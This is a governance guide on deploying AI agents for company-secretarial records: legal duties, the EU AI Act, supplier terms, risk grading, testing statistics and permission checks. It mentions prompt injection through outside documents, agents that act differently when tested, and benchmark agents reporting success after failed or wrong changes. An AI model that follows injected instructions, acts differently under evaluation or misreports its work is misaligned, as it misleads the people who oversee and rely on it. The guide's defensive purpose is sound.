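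The leading case on supervision, *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), arose from the collapse of Barings Bank. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, could hide large losses partly because he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. The court disqualified three directors who had failed to supervise him. It accepted that directors may trust competent staff to a reasonable extent, but held that they must understand the business well enough to oversee what they delegate. A board that lets one agent both change a record and confirm that the change is right repeats part of the arrangement that let Leeson hide his losses.

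Delaware directors face a lower risk of personal liability for poor oversight. Under the *Caremark* line of cases, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring warnings from one they had. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Clerical errors in a register fall far short of bad faith, unless the board hears of them repeatedly and does nothing. In 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility.

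Directors also have to rely on work they have not done themselves. Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on the corporation's records, on information from its officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the corporation chose with reasonable care. The statute describes that expert as a "person", so an agent's analysis probably doesn't qualify as expert advice. But a list of directors that an agent keeps up to date is a record of the corporation, and a director who relies on it in good faith has a much better case for protection. If an officer has checked the agent's analysis and presents it as her own, the director can rely on the officer.

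The UK has no equivalent rule. A court would ask whether the reliance was reasonable, and it can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably. Reliance on an agent's output is easier to defend if the company has tested the agent on that type of task, someone has compared the result with its source, and nothing looked wrong. Reliance is hardest to defend when the directors could have read the document themselves. In the Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors approved accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The court held that relying on management and the auditors did not excuse them from reading the accounts properly. The decision does not bind UK or Delaware courts, and no reported case in either place appears to have decided when a director may rely on an AI agent.

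### False statements to Companies House

The notices naming the wrong Evans also raise a question of criminal law. Section 1112 of the Companies Act 2006 makes it an offence to deliver to the registrar, "without reasonable excuse", a document that is misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular. A person who causes someone else to deliver such a document also commits the offence. Until March 2024, a prosecutor had to prove that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, but the law firm Weightmans points out that this is no longer necessary.

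When a company commits the offence, so does every officer in default. The company secretary is an officer under the Act. An officer is in default if they authorise or permit the breach, take part in it or fail to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. A junior member of the secretary's team who sends the notice may also commit the offence, as the person who delivered it. In England and Wales the fine has no upper limit.

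A more serious offence, under the heading *General false statement offences*, applies to a person who knows that the document is false, and carries up to two years in prison. Parliament also allowed civil penalties of up to £10,000 instead of prosecution, where the registrar is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the conduct amounts to an offence. The same conduct cannot lead to both a penalty and a conviction.

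Most of the uncertainty about agents concerns what counts as a reasonable excuse. According to the government's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023), the excuse covers a company that reasonably relies on information from others that turns out to be untrue, and UK professionals who make an honest mistake while helping companies. If Palmer's own letter had given the wrong leaving date, the group would fit the first example well. With the two Evanses, every source document was correct and the company's own software introduced the error, so it is harder to argue that the group relied on others.

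Whether the excuse is reasonable may then depend on what the person who approved the notice did. If they compared it with the signed resolution and had no reason to suspect that two employees shared a name, they made an honest mistake. Approving all 24 notices in a minute without opening them would be hard to defend as reasonable. No reported case appears to have decided whether relying on an AI agent can be a reasonable excuse.

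It is also unclear whether a company "knows" something because the correct fact is in its agent's memory. Courts normally look for a person whose knowledge they can treat as the company's, which suggests that the agent's memory alone isn't enough. The argument that the company didn't know becomes much weaker once a member of staff notices the error. If the company then confirms to Companies House that its information is up to date, it may be knowingly making a false statement.

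The offence covers only what a company delivers to the registrar, not errors that stay in the entity management system. Weightmans expects further offences for false information given for a company's own register of members.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act applies to companies that use AI systems in the EU, wherever the supplier is based, and to companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. It would apply to the UK group if staff at an Irish subsidiary used the agent, or if an agent in London prepared that subsidiary's filings. An agent built on a language model easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

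Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI intended for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list does not include updating a register of directors, preparing a statutory filing, drafting minutes or sending a bank mandate to the right board. Most company-secretarial uses are therefore not high-risk, at least for work on records.

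The claim fails when the agent evaluates people. An agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk. One that ranks candidates for a non-executive seat may be too, because the heading for this category includes access to self-employment. The list of high-risk uses also covers monitoring employees' performance and assigning tasks based on their individual behaviour, though not assigning tasks by job title. Using an action log to score staff on how often they miss deadlines could therefore make an otherwise ordinary agent high-risk.

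The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for this exemption. A system whose only purpose is to confirm that a director is who he claims to be is not high-risk, even if it uses face recognition.

A company can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. Suppose the company secretary buys a general-purpose agent for filings and later uses it to shortlist candidates for director. That new purpose is high-risk, so the company may become the agent's "provider", the Act's term for the business responsible for a system's design and documentation.

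The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The dates most relevant to a secretary's team are now as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Suppliers must design systems that deal directly with people to tell them so, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
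| Duties for listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work could apply to a meeting tool that reports which employees sounded anxious. Its transparency rule affects any agent that emails task owners or answers a bank's questions. From December 2027, a company using a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. The Act has included a staff AI literacy duty since February 2025, which the European Commission proposed to soften in the Omnibus. Training the people who approve an agent's work is sensible under either version.

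"Not high-risk" means only that a use is outside the categories the EU chose in order to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent outside those categories can still cause a corporate group serious trouble, for example by putting the wrong person on 12 boards.

### Giving each part of the work an owner

IMDA holds that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. But responsibility can become diffuse when several teams and suppliers each handle a part. The framework's case study of PwC Singapore shows how a company can divide responsibility.

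PwC Singapore built an application in which three agents, working mainly in sequence, draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the application serves a legitimate business need and remains accountable for its responsible use, including suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on security, access rights and regulation. The AI Factory, PwC's in-house development team, designs and maintains the application and monitors changes to the underlying model. It also manages updates through a formal process so that users don't have to. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness and approve it before anyone relies on it.

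A group using an agent for company records needs two more roles. The PwC case study describes a single application and does not give the board a task, although IMDA elsewhere makes boards and senior executives responsible for setting permitted uses, limits on data access and routes for escalating problems. PwC also built the application itself, while most company secretaries will buy one. The Palmer group might divide the work like this:

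| Role | Who | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Directors of the parent and of each subsidiary | Which kinds of work the agent may do, how much risk to accept and what the board must hear about |
| Business owner | Group company secretary | Whether the agent suits the task, whether the records are right and who may approve changes |
| System owner | Head of corporate systems | Access, settings, testing, updates and switching the agent off |
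| Approver | Deputy secretary | The specific change or filing that she approves |
| Supplier | Software company | What it has promised in the contract |

The risk team keeps its advisory role, as at PwC. The approver's job differs most, because PwC's specialists review drafts, while the deputy secretary has to spot that a notice has the wrong Evans before it is sent.

Each subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own directors and filing duties, so a decision by the parent's board to use an agent does not authorise the secretary to act for the other 12 companies. Each board should approve the arrangement, and the other shareholder in the joint venture may object to the group's agent handling the joint venture's records.

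One person may hold two roles in a small company, but some combinations are risky. If the system owner also approves changes, he can widen the agent's access and then approve what the agent does with that access. The business owner can act as approver for routine filings if somebody outside her team checks a sample of them.

Every role should have a named person and a deputy. Assigning a role to the "governance team" is not enough, because each member may assume that another is watching the agent. When the business owner leaves, the group should reassign the role before her last day, as it would her authority to sign for a bank account.

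### What to ask of a supplier

If the agent makes a mistake, the company will usually have to answer to outsiders first and then try to recover its losses from the supplier. UNCITRAL's Model Law does not cover the claim against the supplier, so a lot depends on the company's contract with the supplier. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* are of limited help because they are for businesses that use automated systems to contract with each other, not for a customer buying an agent.

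IMDA advises companies to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers how their agents work and handle data. For an agent that changes company records, the contract should cover at least these points:

- The supplier states the agent's intended purpose, what it can read and change, and whether any offered use is high-risk under the EU AI Act.
- Performance promises cover specific tasks, such as recording a resignation with the right person and date. An average accuracy figure across all tasks could hide a poor result on this one.
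- The supplier gives notice before changing the model or the agent's tools, and the customer can test the new version first or delay it.
- Board papers stay confidential. The supplier does not train models on them, names any other firms that process them and deletes them at the end of the contract.
- The agent has its own identity and narrowly limited access keys, and the customer can obtain its logs.
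- The supplier reports incidents promptly and helps to investigate them.
- The liability cap takes account of correcting filings and compensating third parties, and the contract states which losses the supplier will cover.
- The customer can suspend the agent at once and take its records away in a usable form.

A large supplier may refuse to negotiate many of these terms. Software contracts commonly cap liability at a year's fees, which may cover very little of the loss if a bank relies on the wrong signatory. A promise to reimburse fines may be unenforceable if the fine is for a crime. If the supplier will not provide adequate controls, IMDA advises looking for an alternative or reducing what the agent does. For example, a company could still use the product to prepare notices while its own staff enter the data and file them.

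### Accountability on paper

A company secretary might object that putting her name in the table gives the company someone to blame without giving her any way to prevent the mistake. She cannot see why the model chose one David Evans over the other, and the system owner may not know either. IMDA recognises this difficulty, since an agent's actions emerge as it works instead of following fixed logic, and it accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

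An agent's owner is accountable only on paper if she joined the project after the contract was signed, has no budget for testing and cannot switch the agent off. More training in how language models work would not give her control over it.

People already answer for work they cannot follow step by step. A finance director answers for an accounts clerk's work without knowing what the clerk is thinking. The court in *Barings* expected directors to understand the business, notice warnings and supervise, but not to follow every trade. Likewise, the company secretary can check the name, date and company on a notice against the signed resolution without knowing how the model produced the notice.

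This reply works only where someone has the time and means to check the result independently. That is realistic for 24 notices, but with thousands the owner has to rely on samples and automatic checks. Whether approvers actually look at what they approve is a separate problem. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a director's departure is inside information, have no clear source to check against. An agent can collect the facts for that decision, but a person who understands them should make it.

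Before accepting the role, the secretary should therefore ask for the authority to stop the agent and refuse new uses, along with staff time to check its work. If the company will not give her these, the board should not record her as the owner, because the directors would be relying on supervision they know she cannot provide. That would also weaken their own defence if something went wrong.

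## Choosing and testing the actions an agent may take

A company secretary who agrees to be accountable for an agent has to decide which actions it may take. Permission to handle "director changes" is too broad, because it covers actions with very different risks. Processing Ruth Palmer's departure involves reading a letter, looking up a person, entering a date, sending a notice and writing to a bank, and a wrong bank mandate does far more harm than a failed search.

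### Listing and grading the actions

The secretary can start by writing down each action separately, with the record it affects and the system that holds it. "Enter an end date for a director in the entity management system" is narrow enough. She then asks five questions about each action:

- Severity: what could a mistake lead to, and how many records could it affect?
- Reversibility: can the company undo the consequences as well as the entry?
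- Sensitive data: what confidential or personal information does the agent have to read, and does it keep any in memory?
- Outside material: does the agent read anything that people outside the company wrote?
- Human review: can a person check the result against a source in a reasonable time?

Most of these questions come from IMDA's list of factors that make an agent riskier, but the one about human review comes from Dayos, a company whose approach IMDA describes. IMDA also considers how complex the task is, how freely the agent plans, and whether an outside supplier provides the agent, since the customer may then see little of how it works.

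Outside material can contain a prompt injection, hidden instructions that the agent may follow as if its user had given them. Informal messages inside the company can also mislead an agent. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models in a simulated company. In 47 of 57 runs, involving 16 of the models, the agent followed chat messages and reported a support ticket as open. Claude Opus 5.5 did not do so in any of its three runs. An agent that relies on chat messages in this way might take David Evans's start date from a colleague's message instead of the signed minutes.

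Some actions are safe alone but risky together. An agent that can read board papers and send email can leak the papers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences, which can turn a minor error into a major one. Volume also affects risk, so the secretary should grade the largest batch the agent could process, not a single change.

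Each action then gets one of three grades: the agent may act alone, with staff checking a sample afterwards; it may propose a change that takes effect only when a person approves it; or a person does the work. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because handling no sensitive data does not make a wrong filing easier to undo. Any action with serious consequences that are hard to reverse needs at least approval, and if nobody can realistically check the result, a person should do the work from the start.

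### How Dayos graded its IT tickets

Dayos, based in Singapore, sells a platform of agents that work in business software. It replaced its own help-desk system with one of these agents, which now reads every internal IT request. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

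| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket with the employee who raised it, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the list of ledger accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releasing new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

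In tier 1 the agent proposes a solution, the employee accepts it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. A reviewer audits a selection of these tickets biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

IMDA's account gives no error rates, and Dayos sells the product. The boundary between the tiers is also debatable. Access requests are in tier 1 because they are "fully reversible", while changes to permissions are in tier 3. But an employee who wrongly gets access to the payroll folder for an hour can copy it, and removing the access won't delete the copy.

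The method transfers to company records better than the results do. An employee who asks for a new password tries it and knows within a minute whether it works. Nobody tests a director's end date like this, so a wrong one may go unnoticed until a bank queries a signature. A mistake on a support ticket usually harms the employee who raised it, whereas a wrong notice at Companies House misleads people outside the company, and filing it may be an offence. A later audit could find the error, but people could rely on it until then.

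A help desk also sees the same few requests all the time, so an audit soon reveals a pattern of errors, whereas the Palmer group may go years without another finance director leaving a joint venture. The 60, 30 and 10 per cent describe the mix of tickets at Dayos. A secretary who aimed to automate 60 per cent of her register work because Dayos had done so would be setting a target before examining her own work.

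### Grading the Palmer changes

The Palmer group might grade eight of its actions as follows.

| Action | Severity | Can the group undo it? | Sensitive data | Outside material | Can a person check it? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a company or person | Low | Nothing to undo | Personal details | No | Yes, when the result is used | Agent alone |
| Suggest tasks from signed minutes | Low | Yes | Board minutes | Rarely | Yes, against the numbered resolutions | Agent proposes |
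| Remind task owners of a deadline | Low | Yes | Little | No | Seldom necessary | Fixed rules |
| Enter a director's start or end date | High | The field, but not every effect | Personal details | Letters | Yes, against the signed paper | Agent proposes |
| Send an approved notice to Companies House | High | Only by a further filing | Personal details and filing codes | No | Yes, before sending | Fixed rules |
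| File a proposal in the board portal | High | Until the directors act on it | Board papers | Sometimes | Yes, but the approving body takes longer | Agent proposes |
| Send a new mandate to the bank | High | Not if the bank has acted on it | Account details and signatures | The bank's forms | Yes | Treasurer |
| Change the register of members | High | Perhaps only through a court | Home addresses | Share transfer forms | Slowly, with the articles | Company secretary |

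Letting the agent propose bank mandates would save very little time, although the group could allow it because a person could easily check each one. There are only 12 mandates, the banks' forms differ, and the treasurer has to choose the order of the changes anyway.

The same action can need a different grade at another company. In the eleven wholly owned subsidiaries, the agent can propose which body should approve a new signatory. In the joint venture, the approving body depends on a shareholders' agreement, so the secretary should make that decision herself. The grades have no effect until the systems enforce them, because an agent with a tool for changing the register of members may use it even when the table does not permit it.

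### Work that does not need an agent

In two rows of the table, ordinary software that follows fixed rules does the work. IMDA says such software suits some uses better than an agent does. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for government agencies in New South Wales, says that fixed rules suit work with repeatable steps and stable data, and that an agent is more useful when the input is free text or each result determines the next step.

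Its checklist has ten such features, and the guidance suggests simpler automation or a chatbot for tasks that have only a few of them. Reading Palmer's letter counts as working with free text. Sending 24 approved notices meets the volume criterion but almost none of the others. The checklist measures how useful an agent would be and leaves possible harm to a separate risk assessment, so a task can have all ten features and still be too dangerous to give to an agent.

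The Palmer group needs a language model only to turn prose into a company number, a person's number and a date. Once a person has approved these values, ordinary software can fill in the notice, send it, check whether Companies House has accepted it and store the acceptance. This leaves the group with much less agent behaviour to test.

Fixed rules can also improve the agent's own work. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's framework, built an agent to answer security questionnaires and found that it relied on expired documents. The developers recorded each document's version and expiry date, and ordinary software now selects the current documents before the agent reads anything. The Palmer group could use the same approach to keep draft resolutions away from its agent.

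Sometimes the company can drop the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating them. For example, a subsidiary that still updates a separate spreadsheet of its directors could stop, now that the law no longer requires it to keep its own register.

### The dispute over sensitive work

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the other countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance told organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that excludes most of the work in this example, because board minutes are confidential, director records contain personal data, and a bank mandate controls money. Yet Diligent, Board Intelligence and Athennian all sell AI for board or entity records.

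The agencies are mainly worried about attackers. Every tool, document source and memory store gives an attacker another way in, and an agent with wide access can do things for an attacker that the attacker could not do directly. The agencies also expect failures without any attack. Language models do not reliably recognise the limits of their knowledge, and agents may behave differently when tested. The agencies consider the available security tools and evaluation methods immature, and want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until those tools and methods improve.

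The vendors reply that the existing process is also slow and unreliable. An agent could prepare all 24 changes in minutes, and a person would approve them before they take effect. Cyber Sierra reports that in related work at a financial institution in Hong Kong, its agent cut the time for a questionnaire from more than 100 hours of manual work to 15 minutes. That figure does not measure how many answers were wrong.

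Some software companies let their agents do less than they could. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, tells users that its HR agents cannot initiate changes to workers' records. The agents can still review job applicants and summarise employees' profiles, so Workday restricts changing records more than reading sensitive information.

The Five Eyes guidance is also less absolute than that sentence suggests. It describes human approval for high-impact actions, and for high-stakes ones it also recommends agreement between several agents. These controls would have little purpose if agents did only low-risk work.

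The two sides are therefore closer on changing records than they look. If an agent can only propose an end date, and a person checks it against the signed letter, the agent's own action is not much riskier than drafting. But approval does not protect confidentiality, because the agent has read the board minutes before anyone reviews its proposal. A cautious group could give the agent the signed resolutions and letters but withhold the full minutes, and not let it handle unannounced departures. If the group wants to go further than the agencies advise, its board should make that decision and record the reasons.

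### How reliably agents complete office work

Several research teams tested agents on business software in 2026. None of the tests covered company registers, but they involved similar work. An agent had to find the right record, follow a policy and change only what it should.

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in customer relationship management software, which holds customers' details, orders and requests. All three researchers work for Salesforce, which sells such software. In each task, a language model plays the customer, and the agent works on a fresh copy of an invented database. Depending on the task, the researchers check which tools the agent used and in what order, what values it entered, what it told the customer, and whether it changed anything it should have left alone. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check set for that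 task.

The systems succeeded on between 64.32% and 83.60% of tasks. When the whole set was run three times, the best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.53% but completed only 78.20% of the tasks in all three runs.

An agent's reply is poor evidence that it has done the work. For four systems, judging by the reply alone would have raised the measured success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one case, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply and the order of its actions passed the checks, and the error showed up only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155.

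Banerjee and colleagues also tested systems on 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, such as records the agent must not change. The systems obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of trials but completed the task correctly in only 66.8%, so an agent can stay within its authority and still make errors such as entering the wrong date.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models complete the same task. The team, from Microsoft and four universities, built 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy, and gave each model 20 attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.50% of attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.53% of the tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.37% of attempts, and in all 20 attempts on 17.60% of the tasks.

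The best model succeeded in 70.62% of attempts at the bank's tasks. These include giving an employee access to an application, the kind of request that Dayos automates fully. Dayos has an employee confirm each solution, which may catch many of the failures, but the result is still a reason to ask for Dayos's error rate.

On average, about 80% of the failures occurred when an agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, sometimes carrying on as if the step had worked. In about 10%, the agent changed a record incorrectly, for example by updating the wrong one, and it might still report success. A company should count these two kinds of failure separately, because a failed search leaves the register unchanged. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise says that most failures of agents in general are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

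Another test comes closer to a batch of director changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used ten different cases of each type of task in ServiceNow, a widely used help-desk system. With each of four models, an agent working through prepared tools got at least one of the ten cases wrong for every type of task. It got at least one right for between 33% and 55% of the types, depending on the model. The researchers favour a different design, in which the agent types commands into a computer. Newer models have since replaced at least one of the four they used.

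These scores may understate how well an agent would handle the Palmer changes. Many of the tasks require an agent to draw information out of a customer who does not volunteer it, whereas a signed letter and resolution should contain everything needed. The tests are easy in other respects, since the databases that Li and colleagues built have only 72 to 231 rows each, far fewer than a group's real records. A company can't work out its own error rate from either set of results, but it has good reason not to assume that the rate is close to zero.

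### What a small error rate does to 24 changes

Suppose the agent gets 99% of individual changes right. For a batch to be correct, it has to get the first change right, and the second, and so on up to the twenty-fourth. If errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (24 times) = 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

The agent gets all 24 changes in the batch right about 79% of the time. To raise that to 99%, it would need an accuracy of about 99.96% per change, or one error in about 2,400 changes.

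*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar problem within a single task, where small errors compound over many steps. If a change needs five correct steps and each is 99% reliable, the whole change is correct about 95% of the time.

Errors in company records often aren't independent. If the agent mistakes the meeting date for the start date, it will probably do so for every company whose board met that day. In the extreme case, where it gets either all 24 changes right or all 24 wrong, an error rate of 1% means 99% of batches are perfect and 1% are entirely wrong. Fewer batches contain errors than if the errors were independent, but each affected batch does more damage.

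The results from Li and colleagues show that an agent's errors can be concentrated in particular tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of the tasks. It did so on 47.53%. The model was dependable on nearly half the tasks and unreliable on many of the others. Because an average success rate doesn't show this difference, a company should use its own tests to find the kinds of case that go wrong, such as two people with the same name, and send those to a person.

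### Releasing the agent in stages

The group can begin testing with director changes from previous years. For each change, it restores a test copy of the entity management system to its earlier state, gives the agent the original papers and compares the agent's result with the correct one. The copy must not contain later records, because the agent may find the answer in them. Someone must also check the expected answers against the signed papers, since the staff who made the original changes may have made mistakes.

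Besides routine cases, the test set should include the two David Evanses, an unsigned draft beside a signed resolution, a letter with three dates, a joint venture and a document with a hidden instruction. IMDA recommends repeating tests with small variations and checking the tools an agent used as well as the final result. The group should also look at what the agent discloses. When Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent on applications for social assistance, it often gave personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to use everything it had been given.

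The next stage is shadow running, in which staff make the real changes as usual while the agent processes the same papers without being able to alter anything, and someone compares the results. Staff should finish their own work before they see the agent's, or they may copy its mistakes. This stage exposes problems that tests on old cases don't reveal, such as those caused by a new template for minutes.

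The agent can then start making proposals, with a person approving each one. The group records how often approvers correct or reject proposals, and why. A low rejection rate is encouraging only if the approvers are checking the proposals properly. Entering a director's date should stay at this stage, because its grade requires approval however well the agent performs.

Actions that the agent may take alone can move on to limited live use, perhaps in three wholly owned subsidiaries, with a daily cap and a check of every result. If that goes well, the group can extend their use. Before each stage, the group should write down which results would let the agent advance and which would send it back. Digital NSW also advises measuring the existing error rate and processing time before a pilot. Without those figures, the group can't tell whether the agent is an improvement.

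GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, followed a similar sequence with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging during that phase, and by May 2026 it was beginning to extend the agents to developers in other agencies.

### How many test cases are enough

Passing 20 cases without an error sounds reassuring, but an agent that gets one case in ten wrong would do so about 12% of the time. Statisticians ask how likely a clean result would be if the agent were worse than the company can accept. If its true error rate is 1%, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 299 cases:

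0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A test of 299 independent cases with no errors supports an error rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% or higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no errors. A test with one error would need 473 cases to support the same claim, so 299 would be far too few.

| Accuracy per change | Chance that all 24 are right, if errors are independent | Cases without an error needed to support it |
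|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29% | 59 |
| 99% | 79% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 99.96% | 99% | 7,488 |

A group with 40 subsidiaries is unlikely to have 7,488 past director changes to test an agent on, so it can't show by testing alone that the agent could safely make 24 changes without review. It therefore needs the approval step even after a very good test.

Even 299 cases may be hard to find, and the rule applies only if they are independent, so running one case 299 times does not count. Palmer's 24 changes are not 24 independent cases either, because they depend on one letter and a set of nearly identical resolutions. People can invent cases to reach 299, but they tend to invent problems they have already thought of.

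The rule also covers only cases like those in the test. If none of the 299 involves two people with the same name, the result doesn't show how the agent handles that situation. The rule counts a misspelt street and a wrong signatory equally, so the group might accept a few spelling errors but treat one wrong signatory as a failure. If the developers fix the agent after a failed test, they need new cases for the next test, since a fix aimed at known cases may not work on others.

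### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and documents that the company tested, and a newer model can do worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts, while the older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.36%. Sampling error would not easily explain the gap. The two models did about equally well on the consultancy's tasks, but Astra was 16 percentage points behind on car insurance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise concludes that greater capability does not automatically make an agent more reliable.

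IMDA recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review. Its examples include a new model, a modified tool, a change in the law or the business, and a decline in performance. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes to instructions and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy.

When an agent handles company records, even a small edit to its instructions can be risky. A single line telling it to use the meeting date when a start date is unclear could affect every later appointment. The group should therefore retest every action that an edit could influence. When the agent's model is replaced, the group should repeat the full set of past cases and a period of shadow running before the agent makes proposals again.

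A change in the law may also make the expected answers in test cases wrong. Once Companies House requires people who file for companies to verify their identity, an agent that handles an old case exactly as staff did at the time will have failed. Someone therefore has to update the test cases before running them.

Suppliers sometimes change a model without the customer noticing, even if the contract requires them to announce changes. The group can guard against this by testing the agent on a small set of difficult cases every month. If the agent starts to fail them, the secretary's team goes back to making the changes by hand, which it can do only if enough of its staff still know how.

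## Setting permission limits

The Palmer group has decided that its agent may propose a director's end date but may not touch the register of members. To enforce this, it needs permission limits, which are technical restrictions on what an agent can read, change or send. Software outside the model applies them.

### Translating the delegation of authority

The delegation of authority already contains much of the content of these limits. For example, a clause might allow the company secretary to approve filings about directors for any group company once the right body has made the decision. To enforce that clause, the system owner splits it into parts that a computer can check against a request: the requester, the action, the companies covered, the maximum allowed, the expiry date and the required approvers.

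Some clauses are hard to turn into permission limits. People can work with "material contracts" because they can ask a colleague what counts as material, but a program needs a test it can apply. The group can replace the word with a figure, such as £250,000, or send every contract to a person. Letting the agent decide what is material gives it a judgement that the clause reserves for an officer.

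The delegation of authority also limits the agent's access, since IMDA's rule of thumb is that a user should not be able to give an agent more access than she has herself. In practice the agent should have far less. Under the rule of least privilege, a person or agent gets only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The company secretary can change the records of 40 subsidiaries all year, but the agent needs access to the records of only 12 of those subsidiaries for a few weeks.

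### An account of its own

An agent should have its own account in each company system it uses, even though using an employee's login would be quicker because it needs no setup. If the agent uses the deputy secretary's login, for example, the entity management system will record the agent's changes as hers, and after a mistake she can't show which ones she made. The agent can also do everything she can, including approve the changes it has just proposed. Nobody can suspend it without locking her out as well.

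IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, which usually means that the agent's software holds its own secret key. The identity should be linked to someone who is accountable for the agent. IMDA would accept a department, but a named person is safer, in this case the group company secretary. The record should also show in what capacity the agent acted. For example, the agent runs the nightly search for overdue filings as its own scheduled work, but it proposes Palmer's end date on behalf of the employee who asked.

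The group should issue these identities from one central list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise regularly comparing the list with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not on it. These checks will not catch an agent that runs in an employee's logged-in browser, because it looks like the employee to other systems.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems (cited in Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues' 2026 review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*).

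### One request, step by step

Suppose an assistant secretary opens a task for the Palmer changes. The task names the 12 companies and the two directors. It allows 24 changes, with effective dates between 15 March and 30 April 2027, and closes on 30 April. The agent reads Palmer's letter and produces a tool call proposing 31 March as her end date at company 7.

The call goes to a permission check, an ordinary program between the agent and the company's systems. It contains no language model. It compares the call with facts that the group has stored:

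1. Does the key belong to an active agent on the group's list?
2. May the assistant secretary request changes at this company?
3. Is the task still open?
4. Does the task include this company and this person?
5. May this agent propose end dates?
6. Is the call within the limits on dates and on the number of changes?

The program then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for approval. It lets the agent look up Palmer's record straight away. It would refuse an end date of 31 May, which is outside the permitted dates, and record the refusal in the audit log. The call for 31 March passes every check, but the group requires approval for end dates, so the proposal waits for the deputy secretary. If she approves it, the program issues a single-use permit for that company, person and date. Another program then enters the date.

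*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control of this kind, which Fatmi's company develops. The control rewrites each proposed action in a standard form and ties the permit to that form. It blocks the action if it breaks down or finds no rule that applies. In tests on a single computer, none of 10,000 attempts to reuse a permit for a different action succeeded. The median decision took about 2 milliseconds and 95% took less than 10, so checking all 60 of the Palmer group's changes would take less than a second.

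These are the developer's own results. Fatmi calls the control impossible to bypass, but about 0.07% of attempted actions went ahead without a valid permit. He attributes these cases to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test.

A permission check also doesn't verify that a permitted value is correct. An early draft of one resolution gave 15 April as Evans's start date, and that date would pass all six checks. The approver still has to compare the proposal with the signed resolution.

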